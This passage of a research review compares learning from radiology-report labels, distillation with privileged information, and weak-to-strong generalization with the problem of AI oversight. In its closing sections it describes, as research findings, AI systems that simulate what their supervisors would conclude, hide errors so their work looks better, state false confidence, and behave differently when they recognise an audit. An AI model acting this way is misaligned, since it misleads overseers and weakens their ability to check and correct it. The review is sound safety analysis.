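In the top two rows, the student could learn to work out the teacher's information from $x$. In the other two rows it couldn't, and a nearly perfect teacher barely helped. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of recent work on language models, proposes much the same test, in which privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. A radiologist's remark about a visible effusion passes that test, but "decreased since last week" doesn't.

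Another experiment is closer to how hospitals use reports. The teacher saw clean photographs, the student saw noisy copies, and only 300 of the 50,000 images had true labels. Distilling on those 300 alone didn't improve the student, but adding the teacher's soft labels for the rest did, so the benefit came from having many more labeled cases.

### Teachers outside medicine

Google's engineers often have information that they can't use in a live product because it is too slow, expensive or private. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) used such information to label training data for models that run on faster signals. For one classifier of real-time events, 140 existing rules and models voted on the labels, using data such as aggregate statistics and graphs of relationships. A label model merged their votes, and a neural network learned to predict the merged labels from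 signals available as soon as an event happens. The network found 58 percent more events of interest than one trained on labels that marked an event positive whenever any rule fired. This comparison supports using the label model, but it doesn't measure how much was lost by switching to the faster signals.

Two classifiers of online content provide more evidence. The table gives F1 relative to a classifier trained on 11,000 hand-labeled examples for topics and 14,000 for products, which counts as 100. (Google didn't publish the absolute scores.)

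| | Topics | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Merged votes of all the rules | 93.9 | 102.7 |
| Classifier trained on rules that use live features only | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Classifier trained on all the rules | 117.5 | 105.2 |

The classifier trained on all the rules beat their merged votes, although it couldn't use the information that some of the slower rules relied on. Including those slower rules raised F1 by 36 percent for topics and 68 percent for products. Part of that gain may come from having more rules, because the comparison removed the slower ones without replacing them. Bach and colleagues also estimate that the weak labels for products were as useful as about 12,000 hand labels, which is odd because they beat a baseline that used 14,000.

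A teacher can also pass on its internal features, not only labels. In 2015, researchers had over a million labeled color photographs but only a few thousand labeled depth images, which record the distance to each point in a scene. Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015), in *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, used a sensor that takes both kinds of image at once. Without using labels, they trained a depth network to reproduce the internal features that a color network computed for the same scene, minimizing the squared difference. After further training on labeled depth images, the network detected objects with an average precision of 41.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for the previous method.

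They also built a detector without depth labels by attaching the upper layers of a color detector to the depth network. It scored 30.4 percent on seven kinds of object, close to the color detector's 33.0 but far below the 45.0 of a depth detector trained with labels. On beds it beat the color detector by 59.4 to 51.6, perhaps because a bed's shape is easier to recognize than its color.

*SoundNet* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016) trained a sound network on two million unlabeled videos. Image networks gave probabilities for the objects and scenes in the frames, and the sound network learned to predict those probabilities from the soundtrack. A simple classifier then used the sound network's features to learn from a small set of labeled sounds. On a test with 50 kinds of sound, the classifier reached 74.2 percent accuracy, compared with 64.5 for the best earlier method and 81.3 for people.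 An almost identical version of the network scored 72.9 percent when trained with the videos, but only 51.1 percent when trained on the labeled sounds alone.

However, the sound network's features were less useful for classification than those of the image networks that supervised it. On labeled videos of 44 categories, classifiers were 32.4 percent accurate with sound features, 49.4 percent with image features, and 51.4 percent with both. Many things visible in a video make no sound. When clips sound alike, the sound network can only learn the average of the image networks' outputs for them.

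### When the student has to act

For a classifier, that average is a useful answer, but an average of actions can be a bad action in every case.

Suppose there are two closed doors. Opening one of them pays 2 and opening the other costs 2, and the good door changes at random from round to round. A note on the wall says which is which, and reading it costs 0.1. The teacher already knows the answer, so it opens the good door immediately. The student imitates the teacher but sees the same two doors every time. Let $p_L$, $p_R$ and $p_N$ be its probabilities of opening the left door, opening the right door and reading the note. The teacher goes left in half of the rounds and right in the other half, so the student's average penalty is

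$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_R$$

This is lowest when $p_L$ and $p_R$ are both 0.5, which makes $p_N$ 0. The student then opens a door at random, for an average payoff of 0, while reading the note first would give a payoff of 1.9. More demonstrations can't help, because none of them includes reading the note.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns

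$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

where $S$ is the full state, $f(S)$ is the part that the student sees, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. This is the same averaging that gives an image model its output.

In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a line and the student starts in the middle. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The student can't see that far, so it learns to step left or right at random until one end comes into view. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it needs 91 steps on average. Choosing one direction and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 19.

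Weihs and colleagues' version of the doors replaces the note with an extra door that always gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code. Pure imitation scored −0.59. Learning from rewards alone scored 0, since a student is very unlikely to find the code by chance. Their method scored 1, the best possible without knowing the good door. It gives the network a second output, which learns only by imitation. The student imitates the teacher where this output can reproduce the teacher's action, and relies more on rewards elsewhere. They designed this task to expose the problem, so the large difference is unsurprising. In a more realistic simulation, where the student had to find an object in a home, their method succeeded 29.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for imitation and 31.6 percent for rewards alone.

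An image model that only outputs a probability avoids this problem, but one that could also request an earlier film might have it if it learned from radiologists who already had that film and never needed to request it.

### Language models taught by a copy that has the answer

A language model that solves a problem step by step is also acting, because each word it writes affects what it can work out next. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$. A copy of the model then gets the same problem along with privileged information $z$, such as a correct solution or feedback on the attempt, and gives its own probabilities for each next word in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's:

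$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} D\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<k}),\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\Big)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the length of the answer and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. *VASPO* (2026) gives this general form, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a widely used version called SDPO. The method is attractive because the student gets guidance on every word instead of one grade for the whole answer, and the teacher doesn't need to be a larger model.

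The student has something to learn from the copy, because seeing the reference solution makes the copy better at recovering from failed attempts. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a small model continue from its own failed attempts. The copy given the reference solution reached a correct answer in 77 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the student and 32 percent for a copy given an unrelated solution.

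Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured both accuracy and the confidence that models state in their answers. These are their results before and after training with SDPO, in percent (most of the accuracies follow by subtraction):

| Model and task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31.0 → 80.6 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, using software tools | 64.7 → 66.2 | 97.1 → 97.3 |
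| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 33.8 → 63.0 | 83.1 → 94.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, using software tools | 54.4 → 68.0 | 91.1 → 98.5 |

The gains on science questions are large. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all four rows because accuracy rose more than confidence, though Zhang and colleagues emphasize the overconfidence. The models were badly overconfident before training and mostly stayed that way. After training, Olmo's stated confidence on the tool tasks was 98.5 percent, but it got only 68 percent right.

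In the two-door example, the teacher's choices differ from round to round, so averaging them at least leaves the student uncertain. But a copy that has a correct solution is confident about almost every problem, so the average of its confidences is still close to 1. A student that solves only 40 percent of the problems would learn to report near certainty on all of them. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues let the student attempt each problem several times and put its actual success rate into the training target. For Qwen on science questions, this lowered stated confidence to 77.0 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 80.3 percent.

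The copy also doesn't need to check its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in a model's answers to 100 math problems. The model used them an average of 182.5 times per answer without help and 8.8 times when given the full solution. Most of the drop came from the answers being a seventh as long, but the words also appeared a third as often per token.

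They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without seeing the solution. Its score on AIME24, a hard math competition, fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2 after training on those written with the solution. The model had learned to answer as if it already had the solution, much as the student at the doors never learns to read the note. The answers written with the solution were also shorter and expressed less doubt, so length could explain some of the drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern when five models learned from their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five got worse on AIME24, and the largest model fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent.

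Kim and colleagues measured a loss of about 40 percent on AIME24 even with SDPO, where the student writes the answers itself. Giving the copy only the final write-up, without the reasoning, reduced the loss. The same method quickly improved performance in chemistry. They suggest that a narrow set of similar problems rewards short, confident answers, while varied and unfamiliar problems require the model to notice its own mistakes.

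*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that the best student is, on average, less certain than its teacher, which seems to conflict with some of these results. The proof applies to a version of $D$ under which the student learns the plain average of the teacher's probabilities. Zhang and Kim and their colleagues studied the reverse version, which penalizes the student most for words that the teacher would almost never use. If the teacher rarely writes "wait", this penalty strongly pushes the student to stop writing it too.

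A teacher that always succeeds may still be unable to improve its student. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the student writes a string of zeros and ones, and only a string of identical digits is correct. The student picks digits at random. The teacher gets the last digit of the student's string in advance and always predicts that digit, so its own strings would always be correct. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's predictions average 50 percent for each, the same as the student's. Training on them therefore leaves the student unchanged, and with ten digits its success rate stays at 1 in 512.

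It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the answer itself. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that giving the copy an unrelated solved problem trained the student better than giving it the bare answer. Perhaps the student partly learns a style of writing from the example. Results also vary between methods and models. *CEPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that training with SDPO or a similar method lowered a model's scores on four of five benchmarks.

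*DAPD* (2026) gives more direct evidence that unequal information causes the false confidence. It kept the teacher the same but also gave the student privileged information during training, which reduced the false confidence and preserved performance. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) changes the teacher instead. It trains the teacher and student together and rewards the teacher for succeeding while staying close to what the student would do, which should discourage steps that make sense only if you already know the answer.

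### Judges who know the outcome

A supervisor can also have more information because it has data about later events, as in the example where $x^*$ is the patient's next three months. People who train AI systems usually rate an answer as soon as they read it. Suppose a customer reads in a model's answer that a cheap laptop will run a demanding program. The customer is pleased and gives the answer a high rating, but finds out a week later that the program won't start.

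*RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of what would happen if it were given. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on these ratings gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. But evaluators can't penalize a harm that the simulation leaves out, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss effects that develop over several stages.

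How the judge uses hindsight also matters. In the two-door example, a judge who scores only the result would give an average of 0 for guessing and 1.9 for reading the note. A student trained on those scores could learn to read the note, provided it sometimes tries doing so. If the judge instead writes down which door the student should have opened, the student again imitates someone who already knows the right door, and it will learn to guess.

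## Models that see more than their supervisors, and the comparison with AI oversight

A judge with hindsight knows more about a case than the model does, but people who oversee AI systems often know less than the system, because it may have read thousands of lines of logs that they never open. Image models trained on labels from written reports look like an encouraging precedent, since for some findings they seem to have become more accurate than their labels. How far this precedent applies to AI oversight depends on two gaps that are easy to confuse.

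One is a gap in information, meaning what the supervisor and the student can each see about the case. The other is a gap in capability, meaning how well each can use what it sees. A specialist who hasn't seen a scan has less information than the medical student holding it, but more capability. The table sorts several arrangements by both gaps:

| | Student sees nothing that the supervisor lacks | Student sees something that the supervisor lacks |
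|---|---|---|
| Student is no more capable | Judges with hindsight; the reporting radiologist and the image model | A person rating an AI assistant whose work runs in the background |
| Student is more capable | Weak-to-strong experiments, where both models read the same text | Labeling rules and the image model; people overseeing a superhuman AI whose evidence they can't inspect |

Report supervision appears twice because the image model has two supervisors, the labeling rule and the radiologist. The rule is a few lines of code with no access to the film, but its labels are based on the judgment of a radiologist who saw the film, and often older films and the patient's history too. So even if the image model finds more enlarged hearts than the reports mention, it isn't necessarily a better reader than the radiologists who wrote them.

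Judges with hindsight would move down a row in the table if they were rating an AI more capable than themselves, though they would still know something about the outcome that the AI didn't.

### Weak-to-strong experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the capability gap on its own. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

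They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find the best performance it could reach. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate, the student trained on its labels is 70 percent accurate, and the student trained on correct labels is 80 percent accurate, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

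The largest student was GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40 percent when the supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This result is the most relevant to oversight because developers use such predictions to train AI assistants.

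Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

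Both models read the same text in these experiments, so the student had no information its supervisor lacked. The supervisor's mistakes were also predictable from the student's input. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student fitted to the weak labels should therefore imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. For an image model, unlimited data instead averages out any mistakes that can't be predicted from the film.

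The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Many agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and its student agrees with it 80 percent of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of its mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

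Burns and colleagues favor the explanation that a large model has already learned much of the task during pretraining, its general training on text, so the weak labels only have to bring out what it knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, support this explanation. They tested hundreds of saved versions of language models from different stages of pretraining and found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can bring out existing knowledge in small two-layer networks, though they tested their result only on synthetic data.

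A student can also beat its teacher without being more capable. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a teacher and student that both use the same kind of linear regression. The student can do better than the teacher if it gets an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels it doesn't learn enough, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise.

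Training for too long can have a similar effect. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) trained a two-layer network on artificial data labelled by a simpler network. With plenty of data, the student could reach almost zero error early in training, while it still disagreed with some of the labels. Training it until it fitted every label raised its error close to the teacher's.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

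The theory of Lang and colleagues explains how a student can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes even when both see the same input. Two inputs are neighbors if a sensible model should treat them alike, such as a film review and a paraphrase of it. If the labeling rule gets one review wrong but labels most of its paraphrases correctly, a student that gives neighbors the same answer can't repeat the mistake without contradicting the paraphrases' correct labels. Training penalizes those contradictions, so the student gets a lower training loss by correcting the mistake than by copying it.

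This argument works only if the wrongly labeled reviews, as a group, have neighbors among a large enough share of the correctly labeled ones. This property is called expansion. A similar argument applies to reviews the rule skipped, which the student can judge by their labeled neighbors.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with the rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". Of the negative reviews that the rule labeled, it got 11 percent wrong, while the student got at most 4 percent wrong in five training runs. Of the positive reviews that the rule labeled, it got 33 percent wrong and the student up to 35 percent. Expansion was lower for the positive reviews (0.50, compared with 0.85 for the negative ones), and the theory's upper bound on the student's error for them was 37 percent, so the theory didn't guarantee an improvement. On reviews that the rule had skipped,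 the student's error was at most 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones.

Separate inputs are a special case of this theory. Let two cases be neighbors if they have identical films but different reports. An image model has to give both the same answer, because it sees only the film. Now consider the patients who have a finding, and let $\alpha$ be the share of them with a wrong label. If the label errors are independent of the film, a model with a true error rate $e$ disagrees with the labels at the rate

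$$d = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{d - \alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}$$

If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would disagree with 20 percent of them. A model that disagrees with 26 percent of all the labels has a true error rate of (0.26 − 0.20)/(1 − 2 × 0.20), or 10 percent.

The theory assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. Labels for an enlarged heart can violate this assumption when a project counts omissions as negatives. In that case, a model that agrees more with the labels does not necessarily make fewer errors.

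Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simpler kind of student. Its predictions depend linearly on its training labels, and squared error measures its performance. In the main case, the supervisor's error $e$ (here a function of the input, not a rate) splits into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. The student inherits all of $e_\parallel$ and none of $e_\perp$:

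$$\text{supervisor's risk} = \lVert e_\parallel \rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = A + \lVert e_\parallel \rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the squared error that the student would have even with perfect labels.

In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both situations, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these numbers if the two parts of the error have sizes 4 and 1 and $A$ is 2. The student's risk is then 2 + 1 = 3, below the supervisors' error, when it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, above their error, when it can represent only the larger part.

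An image model can't represent most of the label errors caused by misspelled reports, but it can represent those caused by reports that omit enlarged hearts in intensive care patients. Labels with many spelling-related errors could therefore train a better image model than more accurate labels that reproduce reporting habits. This might be why the labels with the higher F1 produced a much worse image model for enlarged cardiomediastinum.

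Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine which kind of error a supervisor makes. They construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same labels in both. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Distinguishing the two situations requires correct labels, but choosing among supervisors may not take many, because the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and not on the size of the student.

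These results don't cover a neural network whose weights are all trained, since its predictions aren't linear in the labels. But unlabeled data falls short for a more general reason, which is that the same observations can fit more than one truth.

### Students that can see what their supervisors see

Unlike an image model, which never sees the report its labels come from, an AI system under human oversight may see everything its supervisors see and more. This makes it much easier for the system to learn its supervisors' mistakes.

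Suppose an AI system maintains a company's servers and can read both the logs and the dashboard, while its supervisors look only at the dashboard. The supervisors train it to say whether the backup worked on each of 1,000 past nights, using labels based on the dashboard. The dashboard was wrong on 50 of those nights, so 50 labels are wrong. A system that reports what the logs show matches 950 labels, while one that predicts what the supervisors will conclude from the dashboard matches all 1,000, so training favors the second. If the supervisors find and remove the 50 wrong labels, both systems match the remaining 950, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them.

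Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer themselves. They worried that the model would become a "human simulator", which Burns and colleagues describe as a model that outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. An image model can simulate its labeler only as far as the labeler's mistakes are predictable from the film, whereas the system in the backup example can do so perfectly because it has the dashboard.

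A student that acts can also change what its supervisor sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behavior and training makes the preferred behavior more common. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happened. In this version, a person sees only an observation $o$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and prefers the example with the higher expected value:

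$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

$G(s')$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s'$. With enough comparisons, the AI learns to maximize how good its behavior looks, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of $G$.

In one of their examples, an assistant installing software can hide error messages from the user. Some invented values show why it would. Leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. When no error appears, the user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure. The user therefore rates the outcome at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure, even when the assistant has hidden a failure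 and the outcome is actually worse. The ratings would reverse only if the user thought a hidden failure was more than 83 percent likely.

Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, a suboptimal AI produced by this kind of training has at least one of two faults. Neither requires an intention to deceive. With deceptive inflation, the AI's work looks better than it is, as when the assistant hides an error. With overjustification, the AI does its work less well in order to make a good impression, for instance by filling its output with unnecessary detail.

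These faults aren't inevitable. If raters knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, their estimates would be right on average. Developers could also account for what the raters couldn't see, which improved performance in small experiments, but they would need to know what the raters believe. In some cases, even unlimited feedback leaves the true values undetermined.

Report supervision avoids this problem because the radiologist finishes the report before anyone trains the image model, so the model can't improve its score by changing what the report says. This protection would weaken if radiologists saw the model's output while writing their reports and the hospital then trained a new model on those reports.

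### Debate with a judge who can't read the text

Debate is a way to narrow the information gap. To test it, researchers have two AI systems read a long text and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge can't read the text and has to decide from their arguments, which can include quotations that a program has checked. Researchers know the correct answer because other people can read the text, so they can measure how often the judge finds it. The AI systems don't have to be more capable than the judge, unlike in the weak-to-strong experiments, which test a difference in capability when both models have the same information.

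Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story must decide whether a character knew about a theft in advance. One debater quotes the character's surprise at the news, and the other quotes an earlier letter in which she planned the theft. The judge can now answer correctly, because the second debater had a reason to look for the letter. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer would have quoted only the surprise.

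Debate should work best when a short passage settles the question. If the evidence is spread over the whole text, or both debaters have misunderstood it, quotations may not help. Burns and colleagues note that methods for helping people supervise AI typically depend on some special structure in the problem, such as answers that are easier to check than to produce. The judge also needs reliable quotations, and people overseeing an AI may have no such evidence if the only account of what it did comes from the AI itself.

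### Where the comparison with X-rays holds

The comparison works best for mistakes that the student can't predict. People who rate AI answers get tired, misread things and click the wrong button. If nothing the AI sees predicts these slips, they should average out over many ratings, as misspellings in reports do. The weak-to-strong results are also encouraging, because a capable model may need only a rough indication of the task, and because larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though one might have expected more capable models to be better imitators.

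Burns and colleagues doubt that this last result will carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining had not taught their students to predict the mistakes of small language models, but it may well teach future models to predict human mistakes, because so much of the training text comes from people. Their students had also probably seen many similar tasks solved during pretraining, which could have made the right answers easier to bring out. To check this second concern, they took an image network that had seen no labels in pretraining and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an older network. It still did much better than AlexNet. This is only partly reassuring, because superhuman abilities might be harder to bring out than the ability to recognize objects in photographs.

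Consistent human biases are a more serious problem than random slips. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the AI can detect and control how confident its answers sound, which is what causes the raters' mistakes. Collecting more ratings would teach the AI this bias more precisely rather than correct it, just as more X-rays would not correct the ranking of enlarged hearts in intensive care.

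Radiologists can look for this kind of error by labeling the X-rays directly, as they did for the CheXpert test set. Those labels are imperfect, but they are independent of the report. Overseers who can't inspect or understand an AI's evidence have no equivalent labels, and Li and Cai's proof suggests that more unlabeled data can't replace them.

As a partial substitute, people could inspect the full logs for a small sample of tasks, or wait for outcomes that settle the question, as judges with hindsight do. But the sample has to include the situations in which supervisors go wrong. Auditing only easy tasks would be like checking the heart labels only for outpatients, whose reports might be nearly complete.

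Auditing also relies on the AI behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. That is a safe assumption for an image model, which only returns a score for each film, but less safe for a system that can recognize an audit and has learned to satisfy its supervisors.
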